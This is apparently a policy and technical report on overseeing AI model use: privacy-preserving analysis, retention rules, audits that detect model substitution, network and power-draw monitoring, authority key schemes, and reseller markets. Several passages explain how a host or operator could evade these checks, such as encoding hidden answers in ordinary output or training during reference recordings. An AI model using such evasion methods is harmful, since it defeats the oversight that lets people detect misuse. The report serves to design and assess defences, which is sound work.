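The researchers did not attack the live system, which would be a harder target. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research teams each studied summaries of about 250,000 conversations. By then the company had changed Clio's name to Anthropic Insights. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

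Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical because it draws a random sample and announces the sampling period only afterwards. Random sampling strongly protects against an attack on one particular conversation. If the sample included one conversation in 100, the attacker would have to plant about 4,900 to get 49 into it, and the target's conversation would still have a 99% chance of being left out. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that the audit did not test for planted conversations.

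Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's resources. It limits how much any one conversation can affect what a system publishes:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the system, D and D′ are two collections that differ by one conversation, and S is any set of possible results. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, a result that had a 10% chance without Maria's conversation has at most about an 11% chance with it. This limit holds however many conversations an attacker plants.

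In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system like Clio with this guarantee at Google Research. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack on Clio. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's later use of Urania on real requests to its image generator. In Google's tests, evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to those of a version without the guarantee.

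The same guarantee that protects Maria also hides a lone user who asks how to make a nerve agent, because no published result can depend much on one conversation. An authority could use such a system to follow trends, but would need something else to catch rare, serious misuse.

### Proofs that keep the text secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation was correct without seeing its secret inputs. In principle, a host could prove that a particular classifier had classified a prompt as acceptable without showing the authority the prompt or the model's parameters. Unlike a TEE, this wouldn't depend on trusting the hardware.

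Proofs for large models still take much too long to produce one for every answer. Zhou and colleagues report that the zkLLM system takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the most capable models are probably far larger. At 15 minutes each, proofs for a million requests a day would require about 10,400 machines running continuously. No major provider is known to use such proofs for its large commercial models.

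Proving a random sample of requests afterwards would be more realistic. Proving one request in 1,000 would take only about ten machines, if the model were small enough and the host had committed to its answers in advance. Proofs may become practical for small classifiers before they do for large models. But a proof would show only that the classifier accepted the prompt, and the classifier could be wrong.

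Another approach, secure multi-party computation, lets several computers run a model together without any of them seeing the prompt. One system needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours.

### How long providers keep the text

Because these methods are either limited or too slow, providers still rely mainly on stored text to find misuse that develops over several requests, such as a cyberattack split into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives this as the reason the company has required 30 days' storage for its most capable models since June 2026.

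The periods below come from OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as they stood in November 2026.

| Service | What the provider keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, by default | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | No fixed period given |
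| Anthropic API, most models | No prompts or answers by default | Not applicable |
| Anthropic API, most capable models | Prompts and answers | 30 days |
| Anthropic API, flagged conversations under any arrangement | Prompts and answers | Up to 2 years |

Some features store more than this. For example, Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days, and both companies can keep uploaded files until the customer deletes them. When customers use Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the stored text stays with the cloud provider.

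Customers need approval for zero data retention, and OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models after notifying the customer in writing. OpenAI may then store flagged text, which its staff can read, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under a separate arrangement, it stores encrypted text that its staff read only if the law requires it.

Both companies have also developed ways to look for patterns without holding the text themselves. OpenAI previewed one such system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls.

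Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a similar system that stores text in the customer's cloud account. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported its public beta in November.

Customer-held storage works well against a thief using a customer's stolen key, because the customer also wants to catch the thief. It is a weaker safeguard when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the customer can delete the evidence. The provider could keep a hash of each stored record, which would at least reveal the deletion.

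### When a court demands the conversations

A court can override a provider's retention period. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered ChatGPT and API customers, except for those using ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or the API with zero data retention. It included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days.

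OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. In November the magistrate judge ordered it to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The users were not parties to the case. Removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a conversation that mentions an unusual job, a small town and an illness.

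If customers stored the text, such a demand would go to them instead. A court could order the health-advice app's maker to produce the text, and a small company might have less money than OpenAI to contest the order.

Even an authority that stores only hashes can help identify a user. In a warrant that became public in October 2025, US Homeland Security investigators asked OpenAI who had typed particular ChatGPT prompts, which a suspect had shared with an undercover agent. An authority with a log of plain hashes could answer the same question by hashing the prompts and looking for a match. If each hash included its own random value, the authority would first have to get those values from the application.

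## What must each party be trusted to do?

Trusting a party here means relying on it to do something that nobody else can easily check. Every protocol described so far requires such trust. For example, an authority that needs an application's random values to check its own log relies on the application to have kept them.

| Party | What it must do honestly | What fails if it doesn't | What could reveal the failure |
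|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Keep to its declared purpose, label users accurately, report every request, show the model's answer unchanged | Purpose checks, blocks on individual users, the application's own log | The host's list of requests, signed answers, complaints from users |
| Intermediary | Pass on requests, answers and user labels unaltered, and use the model the customer chose | The host may read altered text, or see one caller instead of thousands | Signatures on requests and answers, the host's invoices |
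| Model host | Refuse requests without permits, run the declared model, list every request, protect the text | Unapproved use goes unnoticed, and answers may come from another model | Random audits, output fingerprints, attestation, traffic monitoring |
| Authority | Follow its published rules, guard its keys, keep records confidential | False permits look genuine, lawful users lose access, private text gets out | Public logs of decisions, outside review. A leak may never come to light |
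| End user | Use their own account, and have permission for other people's data | Blocks hit the wrong person, and third parties lose their privacy | Login checks, patterns across requests, complaints from third parties |

End users require the least trust, because gateways and classifiers exist partly to deal with hostile users. An application or intermediary that cheats usually leaves a mismatch in another party's records. The host and the authority are harder to check because they produce most of the evidence about themselves.

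### When the application and the host work together

Suppose the maker of the health-advice app wants to sell diagnoses, which its registration forbids, and the host wants the extra fees. They agree that the host will answer 1,000 requests a day without permits and that neither will list them. The authority's permits, the host's list and the app's report still match, so reconciliation does not reveal the extra requests.

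The application provider and the host don't need to conspire if one company owns both. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own models, so it writes both the application's records and the host's for that product.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* classifies claims as contradicted, supported or undecidable. If the two parties may be colluding, the claim that every request had a permit is undecidable even when their lists match, because no independent record shows that the lists are complete. An authority might still be tempted to count matching lists as a pass.

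Better evidence has to come from someone outside the agreement. The authority could send testers who pose as ordinary users, much like OML's provers, and require the app to show each user the permit's nonce along with the answer. If the app hides 1% of its requests at random, 300 test questions have a 95% chance of including a hidden one. But this app hides only requests for diagnoses, so the testers would have to ask for diagnoses. They would also have to avoid being recognised, and they couldn't test a private service that admits only customers its operator knows.

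*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that each service an agent uses sign a receipt for what the agent did there. A service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false receipt, and nobody could tell from that receipt alone. A real order for medicine, however, would probably also produce receipts from a payment company and a courier. Missing receipts are much weaker evidence, because an empty log could mean either that the agent did nothing or that it used services outside the scheme. *HANSARD* similarly requires corroboration from a separate party before investigators name who was responsible.

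Most requests to the health-advice app involve no such service. To find the hidden ones, an outsider has to examine the host itself.

### What an outsider can test about the host

The available methods detect different kinds of cheating, and none covers them all.

| Method | Substituted model | Hidden requests | Hidden training | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits with proofs | Yes, if frequent | No | No | The host can't recognise the auditor |
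| Output fingerprints | Often | No | No | A genuine copy of the model for comparison |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, on the machines checked | No, if they run elsewhere | No, if it runs elsewhere | The chip makers, and nobody tampering with the machines |
| Traffic monitoring | Only if someone reruns the requests | Yes, unless they are rare or disguised | Only if the results leave the building | Monitors on every connection |
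| Measuring electric current | No | No | Yes | Honest recordings of normal work |

### Did the host run the declared model?

A host can save money by running a smaller model than the one it charges for. It can also store the model's numbers less precisely, which is called quantization and tends to lower the quality of answers. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed random audits to catch both:

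1. The host publishes a hash of the full-precision model, which commits it to that model without revealing it.
2. While answering each request, the host records the scores (logits) that the model gives to possible next tokens. It sends the user a hash of this record with the answer.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like anybody else's. Once an answer has arrived, the auditor reveals who is asking and demands a proof.
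4. The host reruns the request on the full-precision model, forcing it to choose the same tokens, and proves how far the recorded scores are from the new ones.

The audit measures the distance between two sets of probabilities because two honest runs of the same model rarely give identical numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.017% of steps when the host was honest. This rose to 1.7% with quantization and 11% when a model about a ninth of the size wrote the answer.

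The audit was set to raise almost no false alarms. It flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from quantized models, depending on the model and the questions, and 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model. Even the low rates are enough if the auditor runs many audits. Guo and colleagues calculate that 3,000 audits a day would give at least a 30% chance per day of exposing a host that cheats on a tenth of its requests. Such a host would have about a one in 40,000 chance of going undetected for a month. An honest host would face a false accusation on at most one day in ten million, although this figure is extrapolated from a few thousand test requests.

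Keeping the records slowed the host by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the answer it checked, which is practical only because audits are rare.

The method assumes an honest auditor and a host that cheats to save money, on at least 10% of requests. If a host used a quantized model for only one request in 1,000, the audits would flag it about as often as they might flag an honest host. A host that removed a model's safety training for one favoured customer would be even less likely to be caught, because the auditor's requests would never reach the altered model. Guo and colleagues describe the audits as needing no trusted hardware. Their prototype needed no special GPUs, but it produced its proofs inside an Intel TEE. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also reduces the work of checking, by letting the client pick one block of the model's layers and recompute only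 that block inside a TEE.

Both methods need the host to keep records and cooperate. Without this, an outsider can still compare the model's answers with those of a genuine copy. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used questions such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Language models are bad at answering randomly, and the answers they give most often differ from model to model. A model typically gave its most common answer to a question about 71% of the time.

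Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, through the router OpenRouter, and collected about 326,000 answers for under $35. With the full set of questions, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 one-word answers per model, both error rates were 10.6%.

These rates are good enough to start an investigation but not to punish anyone. If 10 of 100 hosts were cheating, the full test would flag about 9 of them and about 7 of the 90 honest ones. In the study, 10 of 34 comparisons between providers of supposedly the same model showed differences large enough to suggest that the providers were running different models. Some providers may have substituted a model, but others may have used different settings or quantized the model and disclosed it.

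Fingerprinting works best for open-weight models, which many companies host. If only the developer runs a model, the outsider has no independent copy and can detect only changes since an earlier test. Bruckner had to exclude models whose hidden reasoning users can't switch off, such as OpenAI's o-series. A dishonest host could recognise the test questions and send them to the genuine model, so an auditor should keep rewording them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on outputs often perform poorly against realistic substitution. It proposes examining the reasoning summaries that some hosts return, which might help with the models Bruckner excluded.

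Hardware attestation gives firmer evidence about which program ran. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, built an environment in which several regulators can check an AI agent's behaviour without seeing the model's parameters. For each user prompt, the software lists the relevant regulations, the tools it expects the agent to use and the operating-system functions the agent may call. A reference monitor of the kind Anderson described compares every action with the list and blocks any that doesn't fit. The hardware signs the record of actions and decisions, which each regulator can verify without relying on the others.

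The prototype ran on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU, so a regulator has to trust both manufacturers. Attestation added less than 1% to the running time. The design assumes that nobody with physical access to the machine will attack it, which is a large assumption if the suspect is the host, who owns the machine and has access to it. The system uses a language model to check whether actions comply with laws such as the GDPR, and attestation can't show that the model's judgments are correct. Duddu and colleagues designed the system for testing agents before release. A host that used it for everyday traffic could still answer hidden requests on an ordinary server.

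### Did the host report all its work?

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring every connection between a data centre's AI computers and the outside world, because even a hidden request and its answer must pass through one. A device on each connection hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to an outside auditor, while the host stores the data. Later the auditor picks hashes at random, and the host must give the matching data to a separate facility, which checks it without showing the auditor the text.

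The host might worry that the device sends more than hashes, and the auditor might worry that the host has tampered with the device. The design deals with both problems by splitting the light in the optical fibres. Each side gets a copy of what the other side's equipment transmits, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

This could expose the agreement between the health-advice app and its host. Each hidden request leaves a hash, and the host may have to produce the text behind it. If the host hands over the real text, the authority will find no permit for it, and any other text won't match the hash. With 3,200 random checks, the auditor has a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports 0.1% of its records. If only 10 requests in a million are hidden, the chance falls to about 3%, so random checks are weak against rare misuse here too.

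The host could also disguise the hidden answers by encoding them in the wording of ordinary ones, because honest runs of a model vary slightly and leave the host some choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way even if the facility reran the requests. At that rate, a hidden answer of 1,000 characters would fit into about 400 ordinary answers of 200 tokens each. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released such software in 2026.

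Nobody has yet tested the complete device in hardware. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Separately, inspectors would have to make sure that no other cable, radio or power line carries data out, which would probably be harder because they would need continuing access to the site.

Traffic monitoring can miss work whose results are not sent out, such as training a new model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to one GPU's power supply and recorded the current while the GPU did its declared work, which was idling and answering requests. A program then flagged any current that didn't fit the recorded pattern. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

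The operator can spoil the method by training secretly during the reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the program missed one form of hidden training completely. It still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only on undisguised training would have thought it was working.

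The experiment used a single GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether the same approach could work for a whole facility, where training, unlike ordinary requests, produces a regular rhythm in power use. Neither method would help with the health-advice app, because answering an unreported request uses the same power as answering a reported one.

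### A dishonest or compromised authority

In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates used to verify the identity of websites. They issued more than 500 false ones, including one for Google that somebody used to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. Most browsers accepted the certificates because their signatures were genuine. The attack was discovered after a user's Chrome browser, which had its own list of acceptable certificates for Google, displayed a warning.

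An authority over AI use could fail in the same way. A thief with its key, or a corrupt employee, could issue permits that every host would accept. The authority could also refuse lawful requests, for example from a newspaper that a minister dislikes or a company that competes with the provider. And it could leak what people wrote. A false permit leaves a signed document, but a refusal may look like a technical fault, and copying a file may leave no trace.

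### Dividing the authority's powers

One remedy is to give registration, approval and audit to separate offices, each with its own keys:

| Office | What it does | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Checks operators and lists approved applications | Issue permits or read requests |
| Approval | Issues or refuses permits for listed applications | Add an application or edit the audit log |
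| Audit | Compares the logs and investigates complaints | Register an application or issue a permit |

A corrupt employee in the approval office could still issue a bad permit for a registered application, but couldn't invent an application or erase the evidence. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* points out that the US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, already includes separation of duties and protection of audit records.

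The division requires paying extra staff, and changes in the register take time to reach the approval office. It can also cause the log to lose records. In the same paper's tests, 9.66% of records disappeared without warning when two programs wrote to one log at the same time, and 31.32% disappeared with eight. Three offices therefore need either separate logs or software that makes them take turns writing to a shared one, which adds some delay.

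Separate offices protect very little if they all answer to the same person. In a state, that person might be a minister. When a model's provider is the authority, it is usually the chief executive. Ansari makes the related argument that attestation needs an independent body to vouch for it. An industry that only regulates itself can't supply one, because the companies being checked also set the standards.

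### Approval by two of three key holders

Suppose the approval office, the audit office and an outside body such as a university each hold a key, and the host accepts a permit only if it carries valid signatures from two of them. Assume that each key has a 2% chance of theft in a year, that each signer is available 99% of the time, and that these events are independent. A thief needs at least two keys, and the chance of that is

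3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

| | One signer | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that thieves can issue permits | 2% | 0.12% | 0.0008% |
| Share of the time that permits are available | 99% | 99.97% | 97.0% |

Requiring two of three signers is safer than relying on one, and more reliable, because one signer can be offline without stopping the service. It also prevents any single office from blocking a lawful request. Requiring all three protects better against theft but lets any one of them veto any request.

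The figures depend heavily on the signers being independent of each other. If all three use the same security software, one flaw could expose every key. A second signer who approves every request adds no protection, because a thief with the first key would get the second signature too. Each signer therefore has to examine the request, which doubles the screening work and shows the text to another organisation.

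Having two people review each request is probably not worth it for a million routine requests a day. It is better suited to rare decisions, such as changing the rules, replacing a key, opening stored conversations or giving an application access to a model with strong hacking skills. If there were 20 such decisions a day and two people spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take under seven hours of staff time a day.

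### Public logs and outside review

An authority can publish the hash of every permit in a log that it can't secretly rewrite, as certificate issuers do in Certificate Transparency. If hosts reject permits that are missing from the log, a thief can't use a stolen key without leaving an entry. The maker of the health-advice app could then check its own app's entries for permits it never requested. A million hashes a day take up 32 megabytes. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because a log with names and times would show competitors how busy each application is. The authority could instead publish hashes that include random values and let each operator see the details of its own entries. Hosts would also have to wait for each entry to appear, or accept a signed promise that it will.

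Refusals are harder to log because an authority can fail to answer. The protocol could require the authority to return a signed receipt for each request, with a deadline for the decision. An application with a receipt and no decision would have proof of the delay. If the authority wouldn't give receipts either, the application could submit its request through the outside key holder.

Outside reviewers can check whether the decisions were right, but they should first settle which rule they are testing, over what period, and who keeps the records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server that issues approvals had no record of one, which contradicted the firm's claim. For another, the firm had lost an hour of the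 server's log while moving its storage, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether a person had approved the email. An authority that says two people approve every exception would need the same kind of test. Even complete records would not show whether those people understood what they approved.

Reviewing refusals by sampling takes fairly little work. If reviewers examine 300 random refusals and find all of them justified, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all refusals are unjustified. At ten minutes each, this takes 50 hours. But the reviewers need the text to judge a refusal, which creates another place from which the text can leak. They also need the applications' own copies of refusals, or the authority could leave embarrassing ones out of the sample.

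The authority can record every time somebody opens a stored conversation and require two keys to open one, but neither measure reliably detects a leak, because an employee with permission to read the text can still photograph the screen. The only dependable protection is for the authority to hold less text.

### Twenty mechanisms and who they work against

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, covers 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. They include counting tokens, checking customers' identities, filtering outputs and attesting hardware. Ansari rated 15 as "currently deployable", two as near-term, two as needing more research and one as speculative. A mechanism counts as deployable if at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology in a commercial product. The evidence came from the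 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026.

Ansari then rated which mechanisms would work against adversaries with three levels of capability, up to that of a state, and four roles: a model's developer, a deployer, a user and someone who retrains the model. A deployer can be what this report calls the model host or the application's maker. The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms Ansari rated adequate against users and deployers.

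| Adversary's capability | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High (state level) | 3 | 0 |

Against a state-level deployer, 17 mechanisms were inadequate and three were partly effective: TEE attestation, signed records of tool use, and rate limits. Most of the others fail because they run on the provider's platform, and a state can run models on its own computers. Signatures and attestation work better because they don't depend on the deployer's cooperation, but a state might steal the signing keys.

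The numbers 15 and zero differ because they measure different things. The first shows that companies can sell and operate the technology, not that it works when the company operating it is the one cheating. For example, all four providers offer output filters, but Ansari rated them adequate against unskilled users and inadequate against a moderately capable deployer, who can switch them off. Likewise, providers already publish reports on tests of their models' abilities, but readers have to trust that the provider ran the tests and reported them honestly.

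These ratings are one person's judgement. As a check, a second engineer independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.74 when weighted to count small disagreements less than large ones, and 0.53 unweighted. With only seven items, changing a single rating moves the weighted figure by about 0.13.

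Nobody re-rated the judgements about adversaries, including the finding that no mechanism is adequate against a state-level deployer. Another expert might move some mechanisms between "partial" and "inadequate". The finding that none is adequate is more convincing than the rest of the table because a provider can't meter, filter or suspend a model that runs on somebody else's computers.

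## How much AI use can one authority reach, and should it have that power?

An authority can refuse, record or audit a request only if the request passes through someone accountable to it. People reach AI models by four main routes. The table treats the model's provider as the authority. A state would normally see less than the provider does, unless it ran its own gateway or could make providers hand over their records.

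| Route | Who appears to send the request | What the provider can observe | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | A known customer or application | The text, the volume, and user labels if the application sends them | Refuse the request, block one user or suspend the application |
| Approved intermediary | The intermediary | The text, and user labels if the intermediary passes them on | The same, partly through the intermediary |
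| Unapproved resale | An account that looks like an ordinary customer's | The text, the volume and the reseller's network address | Refuse the request or close the account |
| Open-weight model run privately | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing, once people have downloaded the model |

Resellers undermine registration much more than content screening. If somebody uses a reseller to ask how to make a nerve agent, the question still reaches the provider's classifiers, but the provider loses the user's declared purpose and history, and any way to enforce a ban on a person or region.

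The last row applies strictly only to models on the user's own machines. When a cloud company hosts an open-weight model, it still receives and processes usage data, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. Collecting such data at scale becomes difficult once many small users run the model on private hardware.

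There seems to be no public estimate of how AI use divides among the four routes. The available evidence covers the size of the resale trade, what its customers receive, and how capable open-weight models are.

### The resale trade

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to American models, including Claude and ChatGPT. The developers ban the use of these models in China, but the resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. The description of the building comes from The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which relied on one occupant for it, so it illustrates the trade but doesn't show its size.

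Team Cymru, an internet security company, scanned for the relay servers that resellers use. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days, and the count later passed 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). Each relay pools accounts and issues its own keys to customers, so the AI provider sees only the relay. In one cluster, over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays. No hosting company had more than about 11% of the relays, so persuading any one of them to act would leave most relays running.

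These are counts of servers, so a relay shared by three friends counts as much as one with thousands of customers. Team Cymru also couldn't read the prompts, so it couldn't tell why seventeen relays sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received. The cause could be distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers, or it could be a coding assistant that resends a long conversation with every request. Anthropic is better placed to find out because it receives the text.

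Some of the access on sale is stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for model credentials and victims billed hundreds of thousands of dollars for fraudulent cloud use. In these cases, investigators who use the register to trace activity find the victim rather than the thief.

Attackers appear to be using open models and illegal API resellers, the two routes that an authority sees least. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as attributing the lower cost of attacks to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The quoted passages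 don't include the number of attacks that used each route. The agency also stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so potential victims can protect themselves with ordinary security measures whether or not anyone controls the models.

### What customers of resellers receive

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that resell models in restricted regions without documenting where they send requests. They began with the 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of the 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the same web addresses and eventually found 17 services used in 187 papers. For 15 of the services, they could find no clear information about who ran them.

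They then tested eight models at each of three popular services. In 11 of the 24 combinations, a fingerprinting test matched the answers to a different model from the one on sale. The test had wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases in a controlled trial, so chance alone would explain about one of the 11. However, in four cases the match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, which a reseller would not normally substitute to save money. Some mismatches may therefore reflect outdated labels or errors in the test.

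The differences in quality could be large. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but about 37% through the three services. If the health-advice app bought access this way, its users might get much worse advice than the authority expected when it approved the app to use that model.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked 25 factual and reasoning questions per model, five times each, and compared the answers with official ones collected for the same batch. Ten relays advertised prices below the official ones.

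| Finding | Low-price relays | Other relays |
|---|---|---|
| Answers differed from the official model's | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Still differed 11 to 18 days later | 5 | 1 |

If price made no difference, chance would produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the one in the first row about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but unproven. Two more relays that had passed the first round failed the second. A relay that passes may still be substituting models, because the test flagged only 4% of simulations in which a quarter of Astra's answers were replaced with those of the related model GPT-6 Luna.

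Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. On one question, the official count was 36 and three relays reported about 4,400. The relays may have added hidden instructions or changed the count. The researchers could check the balance at only one of the five relays, and customers there paid for the extra tokens. A permit with a prompt hash would expose added instructions.

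Four relays also returned instructions to use a tool after the researchers had told the model not to use any. The researchers found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless coding and setup requests, although such requests might not trigger an attack aimed at an agent with real credentials.

The non-random sample included only services with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, so it probably missed most of the market that Feldman describes. Wu and colleagues also kept the relays anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any had the developers' permission.

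### How far open-weight models lag behind

For the fourth route, the authority's influence depends on how much better the models it controls are than those it doesn't. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of results from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives several estimates of this gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking skills, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* summarises the results. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares scores on 17 tests.

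| Measurement | Ability | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| LessWrong post | Mixed, tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| LessWrong post | Mixed, tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

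The difference between the last two rows suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can train on the same or similar questions. It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the gap in hacking skills was shrinking, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly. Epoch AI compares the general gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

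If a closed model first showed a dangerous skill in January, then on these figures an open-weight model would match it between April and November. AISI considers the risk from releasing such a model persistent and irreversible. The hardware needed to run one may delay some people a little longer, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor trailed the best models by a year or less.

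In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. An authority that controlled every closed model could not stop somebody from doing the same with an open-weight model on their own computers.

Control of the closed models still gives defenders time. AISI calls the gap a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Whether six months is enough depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes.

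### The case for central oversight

Advocates' main argument is accountability. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, objected that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They thought it democratically illegitimate for only executives who answer to shareholders to have this knowledge and make decisions about such an important technology. Their proposal would require developers of large models to register and confidentially describe each model's size, training and known capabilities.

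The same proposal would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Hadfield and colleagues expected that most or all of those who complied would mean no harm, so the government could look more closely at anyone who avoided registering. The ban would apply to the maker of the health-advice app as a customer, but the registry would hold no record of the app or its requests.

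A second argument is that harm can be invisible to any one company. Stein and colleagues want governments to combine three kinds of information: where companies build models into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. A government could then notice, for example, that an AI system used by many employers was rejecting the same applicants at each one.

Stein and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines population health data with reports from individual doctors and can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it. They also suggest modest first steps, such as asking model hosts for request volumes by industry and region. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies. None of this requires a permit for each request or access to anyone's messages, so the argument for a wider view of AI use supports government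 statistics and incident reporting much better than a central gateway.

Controls on computing power are attractive mainly because they can act quickly. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies verify the identity of their largest customers, as banks do, and report high-risk ones to the US government. A cloud company can suspend a customer at any time, whereas a government that restricts chip exports can't easily recover a chip it has let through.

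These checks could reach some open-weight models that a provider's own oversight can't. But Egan and Heim wanted a computing-power threshold high enough to cover only developers of the most advanced models. Running a finished model for a small group takes far less computing power than developing one, so most private use would stay below the threshold. Lowering it enough to catch that use would mean checking many ordinary cloud customers.

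### Objections and replies

In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that AI removes a practical limit on camera surveillance because it can review footage that nobody has time to watch. He also argued that people who feel watched will change how they behave. These arguments apply at least as strongly to prompts, which can include medical questions and half-formed political opinions. They are also a reason to doubt that monitoring is harmless as long as only software reads the text.

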